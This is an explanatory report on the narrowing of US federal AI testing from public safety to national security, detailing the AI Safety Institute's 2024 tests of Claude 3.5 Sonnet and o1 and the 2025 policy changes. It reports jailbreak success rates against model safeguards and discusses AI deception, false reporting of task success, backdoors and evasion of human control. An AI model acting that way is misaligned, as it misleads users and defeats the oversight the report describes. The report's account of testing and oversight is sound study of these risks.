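# The narrowing of US federal AI testing from public safety to national security, and what it means for safety research

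## What federal AI testing is, and what it covered up to January 2025

In federal AI testing, US government scientists examine what advanced AI models can do, how they behave, and how well their protections withstand deliberate misuse. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train on vast amounts of text. Since November 2023, a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has led the civilian side of this work. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate. The unit began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page.

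For its first fourteen months, the institute worked under a presidential order that named a broad range of harms to the public. From January 2025 the government narrowed the mandate toward national security, chiefly cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and since June 2026 it has classified much of the work. Any estimate of what was lost has to start from what the institute tested before January 2025, which was much less than its founding documents suggest.

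### How testers examine a model

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to act. A tester might give an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a job step by step) a task it cannot finish, then check whether it reports the failure or claims success.

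Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. In a safeguard test, testers try to get the model to answer such requests anyway, usually with "jailbreaks," which are prompts written to get around the training.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model's help than without it. To measure it, researchers can give two groups of novices the same laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to showing whether a model makes a dangerous person more capable of harm, which is what most people care about.

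Pre-deployment testing means the testers get the model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still make changes. The institute's test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 is an example.

None of these measurements can replace another. A model that can break into a network may refuse to, and a jailbreak may undo the refusal. A low capability score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers prompted it badly, so careful testers treat such scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model can also pass every capability and safeguard test and still mislead its user about what it has done.

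### Two reasons for a government to test

A government can test AI models to protect public safety or national security. Public-safety testing covers any serious harm a model may do to people, including harm that doesn't threaten national security. National-security testing covers what hostile governments, terrorists and spies could do with a model.

Biological weapons are a concern for both public safety and national security. A model that walked a novice through making a dangerous virus would threaten both ordinary people and the state, and the government would test for it the same way whichever reason it gave. Much the same is true of cyberattacks on hospitals or the power grid.

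Discrimination is a public safety concern that security agencies have no reason to test for. A model that marks down women when it screens job applicants, for example, harms many people. Deception by a model is harder to classify because it can matter to both public safety and national security. An agent that reports a failed task as finished harms its user, as a faulty product does. The same behavior in a system that guards military networks would be a security problem, but an agency that tests only for weapons-related dangers has little reason to run the test that would catch it early. The government also has security concerns that have little to do with consumer safety, such as whether a model would help a foreign army plan conventional operations.

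In practice, governments have mixed the two. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues for a public tester by citing weapons design by non-experts, new offensive cyber capabilities and persuasive disinformation, as well as the worry that companies in a hurry will skimp on protection. The British counterpart of the AI Safety Institute (here "the UK institute") chose its test domains for their importance to both national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

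Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that national security concerns, above all about cyber and biological weapons, had driven the whole regime of reporting and testing. Belfield still expected the new institutes to evaluate societal impacts and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot readily be stopped. This fits the American record, since security was a large part of federal testing from the start, but people had reason to expect testing to cover more.

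### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. The order opens with a list of harms that includes fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and, last, risks to national security. Its eight principles add privacy, consumer protection in fields such as health care, housing and lending, and the government's own use of AI. Its definition of "AI red-teaming," the adversarial search for a system's flaws, also covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and undesirable behavior by the system.

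The duties that Biden placed on companies were much narrower than this preamble. They applied to makers of a "dual-use foundation model," which the order defines as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples:

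- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The third example matters for what came later because it made a model's own conduct, not only its usefulness to criminals, part of the legal definition of a dangerous model.

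Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers. These had to cover the developers' training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters) and how the weights were protected, and the model's red-team test results, along with any steps taken to make it safer. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order gave no agency the power to block a model's release.

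Until Commerce set better criteria, reporting requirements depended on computing power. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Belfield estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the general threshold for models, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

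NIST's assignments were broader. It was to write generative AI companions to its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on secure software. It was also to start work on benchmarks for auditing harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples, and to help set up testing environments. Its red-teaming guidelines were not to cover AI inside national security systems. The order required the Department of Energy to build tools to evaluate nuclear, chemical and biological threats and dangers to critical infrastructure.

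NIST published the framework in January 2023, before the order, and NIST (2024) describes it as a voluntary resource for organizations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The original version therefore put unfair treatment on a par with insecurity as a risk. The framework sets no pass mark, and following it involves no government test.

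NIST published the generative AI companion in July 2024, and it too covers bias, privacy and false information. On July 26, the last day of its 270-day deadline, NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how far certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. NIST also planned test environments for studying how AI affects individual users and groups in real use. A related program, ARIA, was meant to develop ways of testing AI in realistic settings and to support the AI Safety Institute, according to ANSI's *Understanding AI Capabilities* (2024). These plans were the closest the federal government came to testing for everyday harm. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

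### The institute, its consortium and its agreements

The order did not give any of its testing tasks to the AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), the Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 to carry out the department's duties under the order. In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision with two core principles, which the US Department of Commerce summarized as the ideas that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The problems it listed included missing metrics for the most advanced models and underdeveloped testing methods.

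The institute was small. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a secondary source, puts its initial budget at $10 million and notes that it could neither make companies follow its standards nor block a model it thought unsafe. In February 2024 it set up a consortium of outside organizations, which grew from more than 200 members to more than 280 by December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta joined, as did banks, universities and nonprofit groups. The members were to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI safety, while the institute's own staff tested unreleased models. The members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland.

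The institute gained access to those models through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described as the first of their kind. It would get each company's major new models before and after release, collaborate with the companies on evaluation and risk reduction research, and give safety feedback together with the UK institute. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements were not legally binding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the arrangement and said the UK institute had already tested an earlier Claude model before release. Pre-deployment testing in the United States therefore depended on the companies' consent, and the order's reporting rules did not change that.

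The last addition to federal AI testing in this period was a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the institute announced on November 20, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. According to MeriTalk, the task force covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The institute chaired it, an arrangement that PNNL (2024) traced to Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI. PNNL, an Energy Department laboratory, sent two members.

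According to slides that NIST prepared for its advisory committee, the institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before release and to develop or recommend benchmarks for risks to public safety or national security. It was also to plan cyber, nuclear and radiological tests with the NSA and the Energy Department, and to coordinate with other agencies on classified weapons testing. The institute's work thus began moving toward security, and some of it toward secrecy, under the Biden administration, although the institute kept public safety among its assignments and continued to publish.

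### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its UK counterpart tested the model for a limited period and showed the company their first findings. They published their evaluation on November 19. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's director, called it the "most comprehensive government-led safety evaluation" of an advanced model so far, according to EA Crux Project.

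The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers four domains: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. They compared the Claude model they were testing with its June version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, and the software ran that action on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full run, staff tried a practice set, read the transcripts for faults that were holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and tools. They counted a hacking task as a success if any of ten attempts worked. This rule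 is sensible for hacking because an attacker needs only one success and can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

The AI Safety Institute tested Claude on biology with 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research. They covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning procedures, laboratory protocols, and figures and tables from papers. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it had software for handling them. The questions were about ordinary research, and the institute said it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. It did not run an uplift study, though it recommended one. The UK institute also tested biology but withheld its results.

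The AI Safety Institute tested cyberattack skills with Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from public hacking contests in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Claude solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges of its own, graded by the skill they required. Of these, 32 were private and so less likely to have been in the model's training data. Fourteen tasks were at the "apprentice" level, meaning they called for one to three years in the profession. Claude solved 36 percent of them and its predecessor 29 percent, a difference of only one task.

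The safeguard test gave the clearest result. The AI Safety Institute tested the model on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The requests covered cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and illegal activities in general. An automated grader scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98 percent of answers scored 1. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The UK institute tested the new Claude with an unchanged attack it had written for the older one. The model complied with 77.8 percent of HarmBench requests on a single try and 97.8 percent within five tries. The attack barely affected the model's score on a set of hard science questions, so an attacker would have lost little answer quality.

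Only the UK institute looked directly at harms such as fraud and self-harm. Its private set of requests, written with advice from the British Home Office, included questions on suicide, identity theft and illegal sales. A separate set asked agents to carry out malicious tasks, and a simple attack raised the share of those tasks the model agreed to from 12.9 to 84.4 percent. The US AI Safety Institute did not produce these findings, but American readers got them because the two governments published together.

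The institutes warned that nobody should read the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a narrow set of domains in a short time, had spent much less on each task than a human worker would cost, and expected ordinary users to find better techniques than theirs. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the summary for general readers, calls the findings preliminary and warns that small differences between models may fall within the margin of error.

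### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on December 5, 2024, and the institutes published their test results on December 18. This time US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, but did not test safeguards. The version they tested did not have the full set of protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. It also had trouble using tools, and the testers had to build in ways for it to recover from its errors. They added the upgraded Claude to the models they compared with o1.

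Security agencies took part in the testing. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The cyber experts read transcripts of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

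The main figures from the two tests are below. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the scores are not evidence about the models of 2026.

| Test (institute that ran it) | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
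| Cyber tasks, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning row, 0 percent is the starting model's performance and 100 percent is the best human result. The institutes included this domain because a model that isn't useful for hacking might still help someone build one that is. In the Claude evaluation, the best comparison model scored 46 percent according to the technical report and 48 percent according to NIST's summary. The technical report found no statistically significant gain over the older Claude.

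o1 stood out in cryptography. It solved every Cybench puzzle that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them solved. On other tests, it performed about as well as they did or worse.

The UK cyber figures are uncertain because the samples were small. In the November report, the upgraded Claude scored 36 percent at apprentice level. In the December report, where it was a comparison model and the set had 13 tasks instead of 14, it scored 46 percent. The December report also gives o1's score as 46 percent in its summary but 36 percent in its results section; NIST's summary gives 36. Few of the 47 challenges required a practitioner's skill, only two required an expert's, and none required a state-backed attacker's, so the test was weakest at the level that matters most to a security agency.

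To improve its biology testing, the AI Safety Institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Scores mostly fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated them, though many of the wrong answers were off by one. The institute also tried taking the most common answer from twenty attempts at each cloning question, and by that measure o1, with software tools, matched human experts. Without better test questions and data from uplift studies, it remained uncertain what these results meant for real-world risk.

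Unlike the first two exercises, the third was meant to give the American, British and Singaporean institutes practice in testing together. In October and November 2024 they ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, through three standard tests, one of them in fourteen languages. The institutes did not expect new findings about the model, and NIST acknowledged that models had probably already mastered two of the tests.

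### What the institute reached

OpenAI ran its own tests on o1 before release. The model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, reports tests for harmful content, false statements and bias, and an investigation of whether the model's written reasoning showed signs of deception. The two governments' test of the same model covered none of these subjects. EA Crux Project says the AI Safety Institute's evaluations extended to loss of human control and manipulation, but neither joint report contains such a test. The tasks on AI development bear on loss of control only indirectly, since they measure a model's skill rather than its behavior.

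The institute's choices were defensible because it had a small budget, it first got formal access to the companies' models in August 2024, and biology and cyberattack were the fields where a dangerous model could do the most damage soonest. It may also have tested more than it published, but outsiders can check only the published tests. Those tests did not cover most of the public harms in the order, which had received at most guidance when the mandate changed. The table covers the published record up to January 2025.

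| Harm | How far the institute got | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tests | Both models; few tasks above apprentice level |
| Biological weapons | Partial tests | Ordinary research questions; no weapons knowledge, no uplift study |
| Automation of AI development | Tests | Both models |
| Jailbreaks for weapons, hacking and other crime | One test | Claude only |
| Fraud, suicide and self-harm | No direct test | The UK institute covered them in the Claude safeguard test |
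| Discrimination and bias | Guidance only | NIST's framework and its generative AI companion |
| Loss of privacy, false information | Guidance only | The same two documents |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No published test | On the task force's list |
| Deception by the model, evasion of control, self-replication | No published test | In the order's definition or its reporting rules |
| Harm to workers and to competition | Never reached | In the order's opening list |

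## How the mandate was narrowed, January to July 2025

In the first half of 2025, the Trump administration changed the purpose of federal AI testing, though none of its main orders and announcements on AI prohibited a particular test. It revoked the order that listed harms to the public, rewrote the contract with outside researchers, and in June renamed the AI Safety Institute and gave it new tasks.

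### The January orders

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation takes up one line of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancels 78 Biden-era actions on subjects from migration to Arctic drilling. Its opening section attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" and gives no reason related to AI. Trump also told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum, including the one on AI behind the institute's testing task force. He did not revoke the AI memorandum that day.

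The repeal ended the order's requirement that developers report their red-team results. It also removed the definition that counted a model's ability to evade human control as a danger in its own right. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the repeal did not undo the institute's creation. Testing could continue because the institute's access to unreleased models came from its agreements with the companies, not from the order.

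Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order, which does not contain the word "safety," made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas," without defining the phrase.

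The order required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify anything that might conflict with the new policy or obstruct it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The work open to revision included NIST's guidance on generative AI, which covers bias and false information. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

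The text of the new policy did not rule out testing for everyday harms. An official could have argued that models that defraud people do not promote human flourishing. But no agency now had instructions to do such testing, and any agency that did it risked a finding that the work was an obstacle to dominance.

### Paris and the institute's leadership

The US government had announced the institute at the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. The institute's staff did not attend the Paris summit, held two meetings later in the same series, on February 10 and 11, 2025. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration canceled their trips along with those of other Commerce and Homeland Security officials. Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation, which included two officials from the White House Office of Science and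 Technology Policy.

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI. Britain did not sign either, and within days dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

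Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure the same month. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither organization had a permanent head when news broke of planned layoffs that threatened most of the institute's staff.

The list of delegates to Paris is weak evidence about the testing itself, since it reflects what the government wanted to advertise, not what its scientists measured. The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also sent a different signal at his confirmation hearing. According to Meyer, he praised NIST's AI scientists and called for "a light-touch model" built on standards, like the one the agency had developed for cybersecurity. This suggested that Commerce would keep a technical body of some kind and use it to help industry.

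### The March research agreement

Members of the institute's consortium work with NIST under a cooperative research and development agreement, the standard contract between a federal laboratory and outside partners. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, in which it dropped "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. Wired also reported that NIST had removed work on authenticating content and tracing its origin from the agreement.

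The agreement applied to what outside members contributed, while the institute's own staff tested unreleased models, so it is little evidence of whether those tests changed. It mattered more to universities and nonprofit groups, which took part in the institute's work mainly through the consortium. A researcher who studied discrimination by AI systems could still join, but the agreement no longer listed that subject as something NIST wanted.

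The methods for measuring political slant and discrimination overlap a good deal. A tester can check for discrimination by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's and comparing the model's answers, and for political slant by asking for the same speech on behalf of a Republican and a Democrat. The revised contract therefore did not move NIST away from measuring bias altogether. Neither political slant nor unfair hiring is a weapons risk, so the administration replaced one social concern with another while it narrowed the rest of the mandate toward security.

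In 2026 NIST went on to reorient the consortium as a whole, citing Order 14179 and the action plan that followed from it.

### The new name and the new tasks

The administration did not settle on a new name at once. Two sources told Axios that it would keep the word "safety" (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*). One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

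On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for the center. The natural comparison is with the institute's May 2024 strategic vision, which the department summarized in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

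| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | The Center, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to test for | "Potential and emerging risks" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Guidelines | Evaluation and risk mitigation | Security of AI systems; help with voluntary industry standards |
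| Foreign AI systems | Not among the stated goals | Their capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Partners it names | Industry, civil society, international partners | Industry, other federal agencies |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation; US dominance of standards |

Much stayed the same. The Center remained inside NIST, still relied on companies' consent, and continued to test for cyber and biological dangers. It also kept working with the defense, energy and homeland security departments, as the institute had done through its task force.

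The study of foreign AI was largely new, and so was the instruction to resist other countries' rules. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* described the Center's approach abroad as "capture" instead of collaboration, though it conceded that the old institute had also been a place for the United States to assert its dominance.

The Commerce Department removed the goal of advancing the science of AI safety and stopped mentioning civil society. It did not have to remove fraud or discrimination, because its 2024 summary had not named them. Biden's order had named those harms, but Trump had already revoked it. The institute's mission had been open-ended until June 2025.

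The June examples omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which the institute's task force had covered. The words "such as" mean the list does not exclude them, and the White House named them a month later.

### What counts as a demonstrable risk

The department did not define "demonstrable." On a plain reading, a risk is demonstrable if a tester can show it to a skeptic. When a model breaks into a test network, for example, anyone with the same model and network can repeat the experiment. This standard is useful for a small office that has to persuade companies to fix problems, because the results are hard to dismiss as speculation.

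Diffuse harms are hard to establish under it. Suppose employers use a model to screen applicants, and it picks 10 percent of men for an interview but only 9 percent of equally qualified women. No rejected woman could show that she missed an interview because of this gap. An investigator would need records of about 13,500 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. Yet among a million women, the gap would mean 10,000 lost interviews.

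A laboratory could find the same bias more easily by changing the names on identical résumés, so discrimination is demonstrable in the technical sense. The rest of the department's sentence excludes it by limiting the evaluations to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security." The department's examples are all things an attacker could use.

Harms that have not happened yet raise a different difficulty. Scientists already know what a dangerous pathogen does, so testers only have to show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. For loss of control, they would have to show that a model could escape supervision, that it would tend to do so outside a contrived experiment, and that its operators could not stop it. A complete demonstration would require causing the accident itself. Testers can look for warning signs, such as a model deceiving its supervisor in a staged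 task, but a skeptic can reply that the staging produced the behavior. The institute's older phrase, "potential and emerging risks," had allowed for this work while the evidence was still incomplete.

The June statement includes some testing of how models behave. The Center is to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers that change what it does, and for "other covert, malicious behavior." To find such behavior, testers have to examine whether a system does things it is not supposed to do, which comes close to a propensity evaluation. But the department assigned this task for adversaries' AI systems. For American systems, it included only a general line in the introduction about finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from the United States and abroad.

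### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the plan that Order 14179 had called for. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the plan, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan* that its authors were Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. Ball wrote that agencies could carry out the plan over one to three years with the money and legal powers they already had. The plan consists of more than 100 recommended actions, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

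The Center appears throughout the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its main tasks are to:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, covering cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and foreign influence, especially in critical infrastructure
- examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship
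- help other agencies run their own evaluations, and bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods
- help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders
- take part in research on how models work and how to control them.

The White House argued for testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers. This argument does not depend on distrust of American companies. It is a good reason to test for hacking and weapons risks, but it gives testers less reason to check whether a model misleads its ordinary users.

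The plan mentions publishing the Center's evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate," but does not mention publishing its other evaluations. It does not forbid the Center from publishing its findings on American models.

#### The risk framework

The plan directs NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ..." *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists this among the plan's measures against perceived ideological bias. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality.

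The framework is voluntary and involves no tests, so the instruction did not cancel any. It also did not tell NIST to remove fairness, which the framework lists as a quality of a trustworthy system, so a company could still use the document to check a hiring tool for discrimination. The loss was in the work that comes before testing. A government can't test for a harm until someone has defined it and agreed on how to measure it, and NIST had only produced guidance on false information. NIST is unlikely to build a test for misinformation while it is under orders to remove the word from its framework.

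The plan addresses some public harms through other agencies. The Labor Department was to set up a research hub on how AI affects workers. NIST was to consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic work. The White House also suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That would leave harm in medicine or lending to the agencies that know those fields, which is reasonable if they have the staff and expertise to test models. This approach does not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose behavior falls under no particular regulator.

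#### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

The section on research is hard to square with the claim that the administration had abandoned AI safety. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It proposes a program on three subjects that safety researchers have long worked on:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer
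- control, which covers ways of keeping an AI system within set limits, including when its own behavior is the problem
- adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs that someone has designed to make it fail.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, was to lead the program with the Center and the National Science Foundation. The White House wanted the same subjects to have priority in the next national plan for AI research. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

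The stated purpose is military and security use, where an unpredictable system could cause deaths. The results could still help everyone else if the researchers were free to publish them. For example, a method that detects deception inside a model would work as well for a bank's software as for an army's.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* called the research program a "major investment" at the heart of the plan, but the plan attaches no sum of money to it. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the plan relied on the National Science Foundation, which the administration was gutting. Research is also different from testing. A program on control may produce better tools in a few years, but nobody had told the Center to check whether this year's American models deceive their operators.

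### The administration's reasons

Officials objected most consistently to regulation. The White House wrote in its plan that Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." Trump went further in December 2025, calling Order 14110 "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

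"Paralyze" is hard to defend, since Biden's order required reports but gave no agency the power to stop a release. "Foreshadowed" is fairer, because a government that collects plans and test results from every large developer has some of what it needs for a licensing system, so opponents of licensing had grounds to object early. But their objection applies to compulsory reporting, whereas the institute tested models only by agreement with their developers, an arrangement the administration kept.

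In June, Lutnick complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but gave no example. The institute had no power to regulate, and neither of its published evaluations of unreleased models in 2024 scored political content. Oddly, Lutnick accused others of misusing national security and then made it the standard for the Center's work.

Ball made a much better case for a narrower mandate in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in Hyperdimensional in March 2025. He later joined the White House science office and, according to Statecraft, became the Action Plan's organizing author.

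Ball argued that the Biden-era idea of AI safety was "hopelessly broad" because it ran from algorithmic bias and misinformation to threats to human existence, and no government could carry out a coherent policy on all of it. The breadth, he said, also made the subject partisan. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis, critics could blame AI safety policy, and their anger spread to unrelated work on the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks. Ball considered that work an obvious duty of government. He pointed to recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, in which both companies expected their models to come close to dangerous biological capabilities soon.

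In the essay, Ball called for more money for the institute and, over time, a wider role in measuring how well AI does ordinary jobs. A hospital that wants software to update its records, for instance, has no good way to find out how reliable a product is, and regulators cannot write clear rules without agreed measurements. Ball thought the institute could supply tools for these measurements without having any power to regulate.

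Ball's own view of the institute weakens the case for narrowing its mandate, because Ball thought it had never done the work that critics disliked. Ball wrote that its staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks, that it had published nothing "woke," and that the charge fit its parent agency, NIST, better. If so, the institute had little to cut, and narrowing its mandate mainly gave it political protection. That may have been a real benefit in early 2025, when layoffs threatened to empty it. But Ball described the job as measuring the harm models could do "in the hands of determined malicious actors," which leaves out what a model might do without a malicious user. That definition excludes loss of control and deception, even though they are not partisan subjects in the way that diversity is.

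### Whether the substance changed

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the renaming. He called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's statement by MacKenzie, includes his comments and adds that NIST's work on evaluating AI began under the first Trump administration. In February Carson had criticized the reported cuts at NIST as "a gift to China." But his group wanted the Center to survive, which gave him a reason to stress continuity in public.

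Paulo Carvao of Harvard (2025) described the renaming as a change in national priorities, from a vision of AI governance that emphasized "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all."

Carson's view fits the tests the institute had published, most of which fell well within the June mandate. The draft press release that Axios described also suggests that officials had first planned for continuity. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* predicted that the Center would keep writing guidance and running tests, but noted that Kelly had earlier spoken of watermarking content so that people could recognize synthetic material. The Commerce Department did not include watermarking in the Center's tasks.

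Carvao is more convincing on what the institute might have become. In 2024 it could have added a test for deception or for harm to consumers without changing its mission. After June 2025 its director would have had to explain how the test served national security. The Center could make that case for deception, since armies and spy agencies use AI, but it would struggle to make it for discrimination in hiring.

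The record up to July 2025 supports Carvao less on public accountability. The institute had never been formally accountable to the public. It published its findings voluntarily, and nobody had to act on them. The June statement left the Center in charge of "unclassified evaluations," which it could still publish. "Above all" is also too strong, because the mandate still includes testing American models for weapons risks.

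The two men were partly answering different questions, since Carson was describing the work that survived and Carvao the purpose it now served. On balance, the change of mandate was real, but in mid-2025 the public lost few existing tests because of it. It mostly ruled out tests that the institute had not yet built. Carson said the outcome depended on whether Congress gave the Center enough money and authority.

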